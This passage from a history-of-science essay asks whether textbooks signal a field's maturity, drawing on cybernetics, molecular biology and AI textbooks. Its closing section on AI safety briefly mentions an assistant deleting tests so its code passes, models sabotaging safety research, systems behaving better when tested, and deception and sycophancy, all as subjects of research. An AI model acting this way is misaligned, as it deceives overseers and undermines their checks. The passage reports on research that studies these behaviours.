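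Other fields lost military money under the same amendment, so the amendment alone does not explain why cybernetics did so badly. A department that loses a grant still has students to teach, and when a professor retires it usually looks for another. The Illinois laboratory depended on von Foerster and on research grants. The home disciplines therefore probably matter most, because they explain why cybernetics had no department to help it survive the other setbacks. People could learn from Ashby's book without a teacher, but the book could not replace a department that would appoint von Foerster's successor.

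Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois in 1975 and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. He is frank about the society's own part in the field's troubles, though his background gave him some reason to blame outsiders. The society lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher, held no meetings in the late 1970s and for a few years had a rival in Philadelphia. It usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and its membership fell to about 100. Umpleby (2015), in *Cybernetics*, found no academic programme in the United States that covered the broad field.

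British cybernetics had weak roots in universities from the start. Ashby wrote his textbook while he was director of research at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester. Andrew Pickering's history of the British group, *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), stresses how much of the group's work took place outside academic departments. The University of Reading was an exception. It had a Department of Cybernetics for decades and awarded degrees in the subject before merging the department into a larger school. Few other universities tried to organise teaching around cybernetics.

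### Soviet institutes without agreement

Cybernetics eventually had more than enough institutions in the Soviet Union, but it met hostility at first. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, describes how the press attacked it as an American pseudoscience in the early 1950s and how libraries took Wiener's book off their open shelves. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, found a copy in a secret library and decided the press was wrong. After Stalin's death, he and two eminent mathematicians, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, published a defence of cybernetics in the philosophy journal that had helped lead the attack.

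A national Council for Cybernetics followed in 1959. By the mid-1960s it coordinated about 500 research groups, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Ukraine*. CIA analysts reported that six new institutes in 1965 roughly doubled the number in the country, and that at least four new journals or series appeared in the same period. Later in the decade, cybernetics was one of four divisions of the Academy of Sciences. American officials had already begun to worry about a "cybernetics gap", and Umpleby thinks this fear did more than the Macy conferences to create the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964.

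None of this produced agreement. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to base cybernetics on information, Andrei Markov on networks of causes, and Lyapunov on set theory. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky used "cybernetics" to mean "mess", as when he once called putting a letter in the wrong envelope "a complete cybernetics".

Political protection explains much of the growth of Soviet cybernetics. Linguists and physiologists whose work had been out of favour could continue it as "cybernetic linguistics" or "psychological cybernetics". Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, sees Soviet cybernetics as a movement for reform in science and society that had become "a shallow fashionable trend" by the end of the 1960s. Peters finds that little held the field together in the 1970s except its name and a shared interest in computer modelling. In the 1980s "informatics" replaced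 it.

The Soviet case shows that cybernetics could become an institution. Soviet researchers had plenty of institutes but still did not settle what they were studying, which weakens the idea that American cybernetics needed only more money and more departments. Wiener's personal book, a journal article and a change of political leadership were enough to get the field started there without a textbook.

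### A new school in Canberra

The Australian National University has recently tried again with a School of Cybernetics. *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2025) marks the school's fifth year, and students there were presenting projects for a Master of Applied Cybernetics in October 2026. But the school opened about 65 years after Ashby's textbook, too late to credit the book for it. The school's review of 2025 begins with AI literacy, so students may be learning a rather different subject under the old name.

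The school's position is also uncertain. The ANU *VC's staff update* proposed renaming the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics as the College of Systems and Society, a name now in use. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, counted 28 academic staff and 15 doctoral students. Woroni later apologised for giving too little context for its staffing claims, and noted that the school, like many others, had suffered large budget cuts. After five years, it is too early to tell whether the school will outlast its founders.

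### Whether other fields absorbed cybernetics

Some people would say cybernetics did not fail, because other fields adopted its ideas. Wiener was close to this view by 1961. He recalled that statistical information and control theory had been new and perhaps shocking in 1948, but engineers now knew them so well that "the book may seem trite and commonplace". Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* credits early cybernetics with influencing ergonomics and human-computer interaction and with giving rise to cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

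This is only partly convincing, because some of these fields already had the ideas. Wiener recommended a 1946 book on servomechanisms for its precise treatment of feedback, and traced the subject to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors. He also wrote that the idea of measuring information had occurred to several people, including Shannon, at about the same time. Control engineers and communication engineers would have had most of their mathematics without cybernetics.

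The claim is stronger for fields further from engineering. Family therapists took up second-order cybernetics in the late 1970s, after von Foerster moved to California and got to know a group of them in Palo Alto. They probably would not have found the same ideas in a manual on servomechanisms.

But absorption into other fields did not end the duplication that Wiener and Ashby had most wanted a common language to prevent. Wiener had complained in 1948 that separate disciplines gave the same notion different names and did the same work three or four times. Umpleby reports that this still happens. For example, complex systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute have reinvented ideas from cybernetics and rarely cite it.

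## Founders and synthesizers as authors

Founders write textbooks in which their own research is a main part of the material. In his cybernetics textbook, for example, Ashby taught a law he had worked out himself. Synthesizers mainly organize other people's research, as Stillings and his colleagues did in their introduction to cognitive science.

A natural hypothesis is that founders write textbooks early and shape what a field agrees on, while synthesizers write later and record that agreement. Founders can write as soon as they have something to teach, and they benefit if readers accept their ideas. Synthesizers must wait for a literature to work from.

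### Three authors who are hard to sort

The simplest criterion is the share of a book's central results that are the author's own. Six results were central to molecular biology in 1965: the double helix, the way DNA copies itself, messenger RNA, the operon, the genetic code and the central dogma. Watson helped to discover the double helix and messenger RNA, so his share was

2/6 = 33 percent.

Someone else might choose a different six, but they would probably still find that Watson contributed a large share for one person and that most of the book came from other people's work. He counts here as a founder who also had to summarise a whole field. His best-known mistake, about the central dogma, came when he was summarising one of Crick's ideas.

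Psychologists call Neisser the father of cognitive psychology, but he discovered only two of the 59 phenomena (3 percent) on Newell's list. The figure is rough because Newell was describing the field in 1972, not Neisser's book. Still, Neisser was clearly a synthesizer. His reputation as a founder comes largely from the textbook, so it would be circular to call the textbook founder-written because of that reputation.

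Anderson falls between founder and synthesizer. Most of *Security Engineering* surveys other people's systems and failures, but its main lesson came from his own investigation of cash machine fraud.

### Joining two fields in *Molecular Biology of the Cell*

*Molecular Biology of the Cell* (1983) was Watson's idea, but its six authors wrote mostly about other people's discoveries. In the 1970s, cell biologists described what they saw through microscopes, and few connected it with what molecular biologists were learning about genes and proteins. Lead author Bruce Alberts (2014) recalls in *Daniel Koshland, Jr. Retrospective Oral History Project* that Watson wanted to explain the microscopists' findings in terms of molecules and thought a textbook could "start to drive the field". Co-author Martin Raff, quoted on the web page Bruce Alberts' *Molecular Biology of the Cell & Essential Cell Biology*,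 remembers Watson hoping to modernise how cell biology was taught "and perhaps even how cell biology was done".

In Web of Stories' *James Watson recruits us to write Molecular Biology of the Cell*, Raff says Watson recruited him and his co-authors by arguing that somebody else would soon make any discovery they might make in the lab, but if they did not write the book, "no one's going to do it". Watson also promised them that it would take a summer or two, because they could buy most of the chapters from experts. Seven years later, they had thrown out almost everything they had bought.

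Alberts thinks the experts failed because they knew their subjects too well to see what a beginner would find difficult. He and Raff found a better method in the summer of 1978. Alberts drafted a chapter on biochemistry and Raff one on immunology, then each corrected the other's. Raff knew almost no chemistry and Alberts no immunology, so each draft had a reader who was new to the subject. Watson wrote very little of the first edition. The authors spent more than 365 days together on it, often working twelve to sixteen hours a day in the same room.

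Alberts had to write about subjects outside his speciality, such as the endoplasmic reticulum and the Golgi apparatus, two of the cell's internal compartments. He jokes that he had never heard of them. Since little was known, he made up theories about how they might work. George Palade, an expert on these compartments, would call a theory very interesting and then list ten facts that showed it was nonsense. Without Palade, students might have learned Alberts's guesses as established results.

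The authors also left out most of how the experiments were done, as Watson had in 1965. They decided this did students a disservice, so John Wilson and Tim Hunt wrote a separate book of problems based on the experiments.

Biologists bought *Molecular Biology of the Cell* in large numbers. Kessin reports in *The Story of Molecular Biology of the Cell* that the publisher sold tens of thousands of copies in six months, though one of its owners had expected to sell about a hundred in the first few weeks. Davies (1983), a pathologist who reviewed the book for a local medical journal, had bought his own copy despite his admitted distrust of fashionable biology. Alberts says that many established scientists read it from cover to cover because they did not know the field. This suggests that before 1983 researchers had accepted many results in each of the two fields but did not yet think of the fields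 as one subject.

They would probably have done so anyway. By 1979 biologists could sequence DNA and manipulate particular genes, which gave cell biologists good reason to study molecules. Harvey Lodish and his colleagues also wrote a textbook on the combined subject, which Alberts says they began after seeing how well his had done. If he is right, the first book made the merger happen sooner, but he is describing a competitor, and most of the other testimony comes from his co-authors.

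### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) brought together researchers who disagreed about what they were trying to build. In the second edition, Russell and Norvig sort eight textbook definitions of AI by whether the aim is to produce thinking or behaviour, and whether the standard is human performance or rationality, meaning doing the right thing given what one knows. They chose rational behaviour. The two definitions they quote for it both date from 1998, and the six older ones all belong to other groups.

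Their framework treats every AI system as an agent, which receives percepts (inputs from its surroundings) and performs actions. An agent's design amounts to a function f from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next:

action = f(percept 1, percept 2, …, percept t).

Rules, neural networks and calculations of probability then become different ways of building f, so students can compare them directly. Take a delivery robot that hears that a corridor may be blocked. The corridor takes 2 minutes if it is clear and 12 if it is not, and a ramp always takes 5. A robot with the rule "if anyone reports a blockage, use the ramp" takes 5 minutes. Another robot estimates that such reports are right 20 percent of the time and calculates

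expected time by corridor = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 minutes.

It chooses the corridor and saves a minute on average. But a researcher who wanted to model human thinking might prefer the rule, if that is what people use. The framework assumes that results matter more than resemblance to people, which makes the two robots comparable.

Russell and Norvig did not hide this. They apologised to researchers whose subfields were "less recognizable than they might have been", and said they hoped the agent view would reunite AI with areas such as vision and robotics, which had drifted away. They also report that two other textbooks had adopted the agent perspective by 1998. If we take that as the date of agreement on the boundary, then

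lag on the boundary = 1995 − 1998 = −3 years.

Two textbooks are weak evidence, though David Poole and Alan Mackworth's later textbook, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, defines the field in much the same way. More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition of Russell and Norvig's book by the time of the second, but a teacher could use its algorithms without teaching the agent framework. The framework was not a new idea either. Newell's Soar was already a complete agent, and economists had long studied rational choice. Russell had co-written a book on limited rationality in 1991, so the framework was close to his own research, even though other people had developed most of the algorithms.

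### Missing rivals and premature agreement

A founder may leave out rival approaches, or mention them only as mistakes. Even the instruction set that Hennessy and Patterson invented for their book was a RISC design. Sutton and Barto did better by recommending a competing book, though students who didn't read it would have learned the subject in Sutton and Barto's terms.

Synthesizers have less reason to exclude anyone, but they can make a disagreement look settled by giving both sides a place in one scheme. Russell and Norvig wrote that the question of whether symbols really explain cognition was still unanswered, then added that "the current view" was that symbolic and connectionist approaches are complementary. Not all the psychologists still arguing about the past tense would have agreed. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig took AI's shift towards mathematical theories as a sign of "stability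 and maturity", but wondered whether a new idea without much theory behind it would disrupt that stability, which is roughly what deep learning later did.

A common framework can also spread an assumption that its own authors come to doubt. Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that rationality "won out" as AI's notion of intelligence, and that researchers therefore build machines to pursue fixed objectives. He now thinks this approach will become untenable as AI moves into the real world, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. He would rather have machines that are uncertain about what people want.

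### Testing the hypothesis against fourteen books

The table gives the lag in years for each layer that has a date, with a plus sign where agreement came first.

| Book | Author type | Agreed beforehand | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill, 1951 | Founder | None shown | Name −17 |
| Ashby, 1956 | Founder | Name | Name +3 or more |
| Watson, 1965 | Founder | Problems, most results | Results −1 to +8 |
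| Neisser, 1967 | Synthesizer | Boundary | Boundary +2 or more; name −3 |
| Knuth, 1968 | Founder | Most of the boundary | Name 0; methods as low as −10 |
| Lachman and colleagues, 1979 | Synthesizer | Name, boundary | Name +9 |
| Mead and Conway, 1979 | Founder | Some results | Methods −8 |
| Alberts and others, 1983 | Synthesizer | Results in each field | Boundary negative, size unknown |
| Stillings and colleagues, 1987 | Synthesizer | Name | Name +10 |
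| Hennessy and Patterson, 1990 | Founder | Methods, results | Methods +2; results +1 |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Synthesizer | Name, some methods | Name up to +39; boundary −3 |
| Sutton and Barto, 1998 | Founder | Results | Results +2 or more |
| Anderson, 2001 | Mixed | Some results | Boundary −18 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016 | Mixed | Methods | Methods up to +4; results −10 or lower |

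The evidence does not support the hypothesis as stated. Only three of the seven founder-written books in the table came well before agreement on any layer that has a date. Two more founder-written books, Abelson and Sussman's and McClelland and Rumelhart's, are not in the table because their fields never agreed on the methods the books taught. Counting both as early would raise the total to five of nine.

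It is risky to compare a lag on methods with a lag on a name, and the name is the only layer with dates for both founders and synthesizers. The founders' lags are −17, 0 and +3, and the synthesizers' are −3, +9, +10 and up to +39. Founders do tend to come earlier. But there are 35 ways to place three founders in an order of seven books, and four of them favour the hypothesis at least this much, so chance alone would produce such a result

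4/35 = 11 percent of the time.

The earliest book, by Wilkes and his colleagues, did not propose a name for the field, so the evidence that founders write earlier is weak.

Synthesizers can do more than record agreement. Neisser gave cognitive psychology its name, Alberts and his co-authors helped join two fields, and Russell and Norvig promoted a definition that few textbooks had used.

The table suggests a different division of labour between founders and synthesizers. Founders with new methods to teach (Knuth, and Mead and Conway) wrote the books that came well before agreement on methods. The synthesizers' negative lags are all on names and boundaries. This makes sense, because someone who redraws a field's boundary has to cover many people's work. But the pattern comes from the same fourteen books, most of them famous, so it needs testing on others.

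### Revising a book without its first author

If researchers agree on the core of a field, people other than the first author should be able to revise its textbook. Witkowski and Stillman recount that Watson wrote the first three editions of *Molecular Biology of the Gene* alone and that others increasingly took over from the fourth. In *More Than Just a Top Textbook*, Davis called the 1987 edition "essentially a new book", but the changes Davis describes are mostly additions, such as gene cloning and rapid sequencing, which the previous edition had barely mentioned or left out.

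The new authors were Nancy Hopkins, Jeffrey Roberts, Joan Steitz and Alan Weiner. Watson had supported Hopkins and Steitz early in their careers, so they probably shared his view of the subject. Successors from a rival laboratory would have been a harder test of that view.

Alberts and his co-authors choose successors by paying scientists to draft chapters. Those who write well and accept criticism may join a later edition as authors. Alexander Johnson and Peter Walter joined this way for the fourth edition, but Alberts was still lead author when the seventh came out in 2022. He says they could never predict who would do well, even though they asked only excellent scientists. So a failed succession may just mean the new author could not write for students.

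Russell and Norvig's fourth edition lists nine contributing writers, including Judea Pearl, who developed a leading method for reasoning with probabilities, and Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the textbook *Deep Learning*. Only two of the nine had contributed to the third edition. Specialists can evidently update the chapters, but nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep the rational agent as the book's organizing idea without Russell and Norvig.

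When new authors take over a textbook, that is only modest evidence that its field has matured. Publishers want to keep a profitable title going, and other people adapted Abelson and Sussman's book to JavaScript even though teachers still disagree about how to begin teaching programming. Nobody has taken over *The Art of Computer Programming*, yet the analysis of algorithms has been a standard part of teaching since the 1970s.

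## Whether AI safety textbooks show a mature field

The main AI safety textbooks are too new for other authors to have taken them over. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want.

Since these textbooks exist, someone might argue that the field is mature:

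- Textbooks appear when a field has consensus.
- AI safety has textbooks.
- Therefore AI safety has consensus.

The second step is true, though the books differ a good deal.

### The textbooks and courses

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) for readers with no technical background. The center has run free online courses based on it. The book's eight chapters cover catastrophic risks, how AI works, the safety of single systems, safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance. When the center announced the book in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), it said that no text had yet combined the necessary disciplines.

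The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It is more technical than Hendrycks's book and grew out of a seminar that Segerie taught at two French universities. Four of its nine chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. The other five cover how to test AI systems, tell them what we want, predict what they learn from training, supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and understand their internal workings.

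Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) teaches one technique, RLHF, to readers who know some machine learning. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Lambert built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote the book because important topics had "no canonical references", and he wanted it to capture "the first stable literature for RLHF". Manning published the print edition in July 2026, and Lambert still corrects the web version.

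Other authors define the subject differently. Travis LaCroix wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) after struggling to find a suitable textbook for a course he taught in Canada, according to Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025). *Trustworthy AI* (Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2026), from Cambridge University Press, covers trustworthy and responsible AI, ethics and governance.

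Some universities teach AI safety without a textbook. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) from research papers, with guest lecturers from AI companies and student experiments. He taught it again in autumn 2026. This is only weak evidence that the textbooks were unsuitable, because Barak had written in *Call for suggestions* that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material.

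### How much a textbook proves

The historical cases contradict the first step of the argument. Mead and Conway taught a chip design method about eight years before the industry began to accept it, and cognitive scientists have had textbooks since the 1980s without agreeing on methods. If the estimated lags are accurate, five of the fourteen books compared in the previous section appeared more than three years before agreement on at least one layer.

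A weaker claim survives, which is that a textbook is some evidence of consensus. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that a young field has consensus. Suppose also that a field with consensus has a 90 percent chance of having a textbook, and a field without it has a 60 percent chance. Once we learn that the field has a textbook,

chance of consensus = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69 = 39 percent.

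These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the evidence is weak. Fields without consensus often get textbooks too, so finding one raises the estimate by just nine points. Finding no textbook would change it more:

chance of consensus = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.03/0.31 = 10 percent.

For AI safety, 60 percent is probably too low for the chance of a textbook without consensus. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, helped pay for the *AI Safety Atlas*, and its authors could put it online without persuading a publisher that there was a market. They also thought time was short. In their appeal on the funding site Manifund, also titled *AI Safety Atlas*, they cited AI company heads who expected transformative AI within three years, and they argued that newcomers now had to learn in months what had once taken years. None of these reasons depends on researchers agreeing.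 If the chance of a textbook without consensus is 85 percent, the textbook raises the estimate only from 30 to 31 percent.

Several textbooks are better evidence of a mature field than one, but not by as much as you might expect, because urgency and charitable funding could produce three books in a divided field as easily as one.

Grey and colleagues do not claim much consensus in their textbook. They tell readers that AI safety is just starting to gain momentum as a field. An earlier draft of one chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, warned that new insights could challenge many of the considerations in the textbook. Lachman and colleagues, by contrast, told psychology students in 1979 that their field had reached normal science.

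### Textbooks that nobody remembers

The historical cases also make textbooks look like better evidence of a mature field than they are. We remember the textbooks by Watson, Knuth, and Sutton and Barto because they succeeded, and a textbook is more likely to succeed if its field goes on to accept what it teaches. Premature textbooks in fields that later broke up or changed direction mostly go out of print, and historians rarely write about them.

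Suppose that there are 100 young fields with the chances given above. Then 27 fields have both consensus and a textbook, and 42 have a textbook without consensus. If historians remember 18 of the first group and only 7 of the second, someone who studies the remembered books will find that

18/25 = 72 percent

came from fields with consensus. The true figure is 27 out of 69, or 39 percent.

This bias affects the comparisons in earlier sections, which include few failures. Even Chris Clare's book on digital circuits comes up mainly because one of his colleagues wrote about it.

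AI safety may already have a forgotten textbook. Before the *AI Safety Atlas* had its present name, two editors began an online textbook planned for release chapter by chapter, but no finished version seems to have appeared. The editors warned that a textbook defines its field, so the wrong one could establish the wrong questions and priorities. They thought the risk worth taking and cited Nielsen and Chuang's textbook on quantum computing, which came out in 2000, only six years after the field's most famous algorithm. That is a good precedent, but early textbooks that failed are less likely to be remembered.

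### Name and boundary

Researchers widely use the name "AI safety". Harvard, Princeton and the University of Tübingen have offered courses with those words in the title, and more than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Teaching materials on AI safety do not agree on what the term covers. *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos's slides for a Stanford course, distinguishes four kinds of problem: systems pursuing the wrong goals, accidents, misuse by people, and effects on society such as mass unemployment. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a seven-week course in Japan that they developed in response to present-day risks such as false answers, bias and attacks on chatbots. The first subject in Hendrycks's book is catastrophe.

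LaCroix would also change what counts as an alignment problem. People usually define the alignment problem as making an AI system's goals match human values, and often justify it by the danger from future systems far more capable than people. LaCroix defines it as a problem that can arise whenever someone delegates a task to an AI system. The system may have the wrong objective, the person may lack information about it, or the people affected may want different things. This definition includes biased hiring software, and LaCroix leaves superintelligence to an appendix.

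Even a friendly reviewer thought this went too far. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, accepts the part about wrong objectives. But he imagines a child who dies in a mine supplying minerals for computer chips, and asks how her death could be a delegation problem when she had no part in delegating the task.

The contents of the books and courses also vary:

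| Subject | Hendrycks | *AI Safety Atlas* | MIT AI Alignment | Fields Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Chapter | Chapter | One week | None |
| Interpretability | Part of a chapter | Chapter | Shared week | Two weeks |
| Supervising more capable systems | No heading | Chapter | Shared week | One week |
| Game theory | Chapter | None | None | One week |
| Safety engineering | Chapter | None | None | None |
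| Machine ethics | Chapter | None | None | None |
| Decision theory | Appendix on utility | Planned, then left out | None | One week |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system. The last two columns come from *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading course run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, and *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), the Fields Institute's course for mathematicians in Toronto.

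Hendrycks has eight chapters and the *AI Safety Atlas* has nine. They both give a chapter to only three subjects: risks, governance, and what AI can do and why it improves. So the share of subjects in common is

3/(8 + 9 − 3) = 21 percent.

This understates how much they share, because Hendrycks covers several of the other book's subjects in his chapter on single systems. But four of his eight chapters (safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and collective action) have no counterpart in the *AI Safety Atlas*. Grey and colleagues fairly call the two books complementary, but complementary books are weak evidence that the field agrees on a core.

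Vocabulary is unsettled as well. Suppose a programming assistant has to make some software pass its tests, and it deletes the tests. Depending on the author and the emphasis, this is proxy gaming, reward hacking, specification gaming or reward misspecification. According to an earlier Manifund appeal for what became the *AI Safety Atlas*, these overlapping terms confuse students and waste researchers' time. If the field settled on one textbook's term, that would be good evidence of the book's influence, but in 2026 the student group at MIT taught "specification gaming", while Harvard had a lecture on "reward hacking".

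### Problems, methods and results

Agreement on problems is further along. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research into broad areas, including how to assess risks and how to build reliable systems. The second area covers specifying a system's purpose, building the system and verifying that it works as specified. This is evidence independent of the textbooks. If we take 2026 as the latest date of agreement, then

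lag on problems = 2024 − 2026 = −2 years at least,

which is too small to mean much. But a list this broad can include almost everyone's research, so people can sign it while disagreeing about what matters most. Like the British committee that defined cyber security in 2019, its contributors may also be creating some of the agreement they describe.

The clearest agreement on methods is in Lambert's book. RLHF gives the model a reward for each answer and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point:

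objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can give only two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. The reward is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. With the usual measure of distance, the best new probability of A is

e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 1).

This is 73 percent if β is 1 and 98 percent if β is 0.25. Anyone who works through the algebra will get the same numbers. But the rewards come from a model of people's preferences, and that model can be wrong. If it gives a flattering answer the higher reward, the weaker penalty makes the system more likely to flatter. Lambert has a chapter on this problem, called over-optimisation, and considers it inevitable when the reward only approximates what people want.

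Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models "are not strongly established", and that published results are often noisy and hard to reproduce. His book is mainly about making language models useful, and agreement on how to do this is only partial evidence of agreement on how to make very capable systems safe.

AI safety researchers have the least agreement on results. The Fields Institute's course description says that many foundational questions in the field remain open and presents this as attractive to students who want to contribute something new.

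### Which precedents fit

Hendrycks's book, like Anderson's *Security Engineering*, brings ideas from safety engineering to a newer field. But Anderson had a large collection of real frauds to teach from, while the catastrophes that most concern Hendrycks have not happened.

A closer precedent is Ashby's cybernetics textbook. Ashby's law was a theorem, and the hard part was deciding how to apply it. Hendrycks likewise relies on what the Center for AI Safety calls "time-tested" frameworks from other disciplines, such as game theory. One section of his book is on nines of reliability, which is a way to count how dependable a system is. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time has three nines. If it does 1,000 independent tasks, the chance that none goes wrong is

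0.999^1000 = 37 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, but an AI system might behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it, which would make 99.9 percent the wrong starting number. Although the framework comes from a mature field, researchers still have to establish when it applies to AI.

The *AI Safety Atlas* developed much as Mead and Conway's book did. Grey and colleagues tried out drafts on students, collected complaints and rewrote the chapters. But Conway's students also found out whether their chips worked, whereas Grey and colleagues collect ratings from readers, aiming for 4.5 out of 5 on how well readers feel they understand the material. These ratings are a sensible way to improve the explanations, but they don't test whether the material is true, since students can feel they understand a false theory.

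Lambert's position is most like that of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville in 2016. They taught methods that clearly worked, although the field had not agreed on why, and Lambert says the question of what RLHF offers a model is still hard to answer. But Lambert has less open research to draw on, and has to reconstruct some of the best methods from research "often hidden within large technology companies".

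LaCroix's book is closest to Abelson and Sussman's, because both teach a subject through one contested view of it. Nyrup says he probably wouldn't assign only some of LaCroix's chapters without including the one that defines the problem, or at least spending some class time on LaCroix's project. But students can run the programs in Abelson and Sussman's book even if they disagree with its philosophy.

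### Whether experts agree about research

The best independent measurement of agreement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. The test first required knowing how often human experts agreed.

A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience were then recruited. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

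Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair:

| Judgments included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. We can therefore express agreement as the share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

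before discussion = (53 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 6 percent

final set = (77 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 54 percent.

The final set consists of easy cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both judgments and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, or 18 percent, had strong confidence. A different researcher had also scored both proposals in only 50 of the 92 final pairs, and agreement on those was 83 percent.

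It would be easy to conclude from the 53 percent that the field has no consensus at all. But research proposals belong to a field's frontier, where physicists agree about as much as sociologists do. The researchers also worked quickly. They had 90 minutes to assess the proposals for five questions, with three proposals each, so

90/15 = 6 minutes per proposal.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this sort of setup gave anyone enough resources to form a considered opinion. Ten people are also a small sample, and some judged areas outside their speciality.

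Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons for disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work, a problem that a good textbook could help with. In 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which happens in every field.

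The largest named category, at 23 percent, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. This is the study's best evidence that the field's core is unsettled, because researchers in a mature field would know roughly what to expect from their standard techniques. Textbooks can't include that knowledge until researchers have done the experiments.

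### The 2024 books two years later

A student who has learned the core of a field should be able to make sense of new results, so work from 2026 offers another test of the books. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Grey and colleagues divide safety tests into those of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and whether people can keep control of a system that works against them. A reader of their book would recognise the sabotage test as mainly a test of what a system tends to do. By Grey and colleagues' account, Hendrycks fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into a single subsection, so his readers would have less to help them interpret the study.

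Neither book has a chapter on AI systems that do safety research. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported that AI agents had devised training methods that significantly reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The Toronto course now covers the automation of AI research in its first week.

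Training has changed too. Lambert says he and his colleagues introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024. In this method, a program checks whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics, so nobody has to predict what people would prefer. The latest version of Lambert's book has a chapter on it. The outline of the *AI Safety Atlas* mentions learning from human examples and from feedback, but not this method.

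So the categories have lasted better than the lists of methods, as they did in deep learning. But this is a lenient test, because a chapter called "Risks" can cover almost any new problem.

Revising a textbook at this speed takes a lot of work. Grey and colleagues admitted in early 2025 that it had become increasingly difficult to keep up with the literature. They estimated that each section needed at least 20 hours to update, and each chapter has three to five sections. Updating all nine chapters once would therefore take at least

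9 × 3 × 20 = 540 hours,

and possibly 900, for a project with one full-time author. They have started using AI tools to search and summarise the sources.

### The case that the field is maturing

There is better evidence than the textbooks for the view that AI safety is maturing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a special track on alignment at its 2025 conference. *An alignment journal coming soon* announced a peer-reviewed journal whose advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Harvard has repeated its course, and Tübingen's course had weekly exercise sessions in summer 2026.

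The strongest evidence of maturity is that researchers can now measure some of the problems. Chen and colleagues could set AI agents to work on deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks for these failures already existed. Newell complained that psychologists' experiments did not add up to a coherent body of knowledge, but AI safety researchers who use the same benchmark can at least see whether one method does better than another on it.

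This case is convincing for failures that people can already observe and score. It is weaker for systems that deceive their testers or are much more capable than their supervisors, because a good score might not be strong evidence that such a system is safe. The field could therefore be fairly mature in its work on observable failures but immature in its work on these harder problems, which include the risks that led many people to start the field.

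### Better signs than a textbook

A better sign of maturity would be books by independent authors that agree on the field's core ideas. The *AI Safety Atlas* and the MIT reading course cover similar topics, but both draw on a curriculum from BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. It would be stronger evidence if LaCroix or Dignum, who start from AI ethics, agreed with Hendrycks on what makes a safety test trustworthy.

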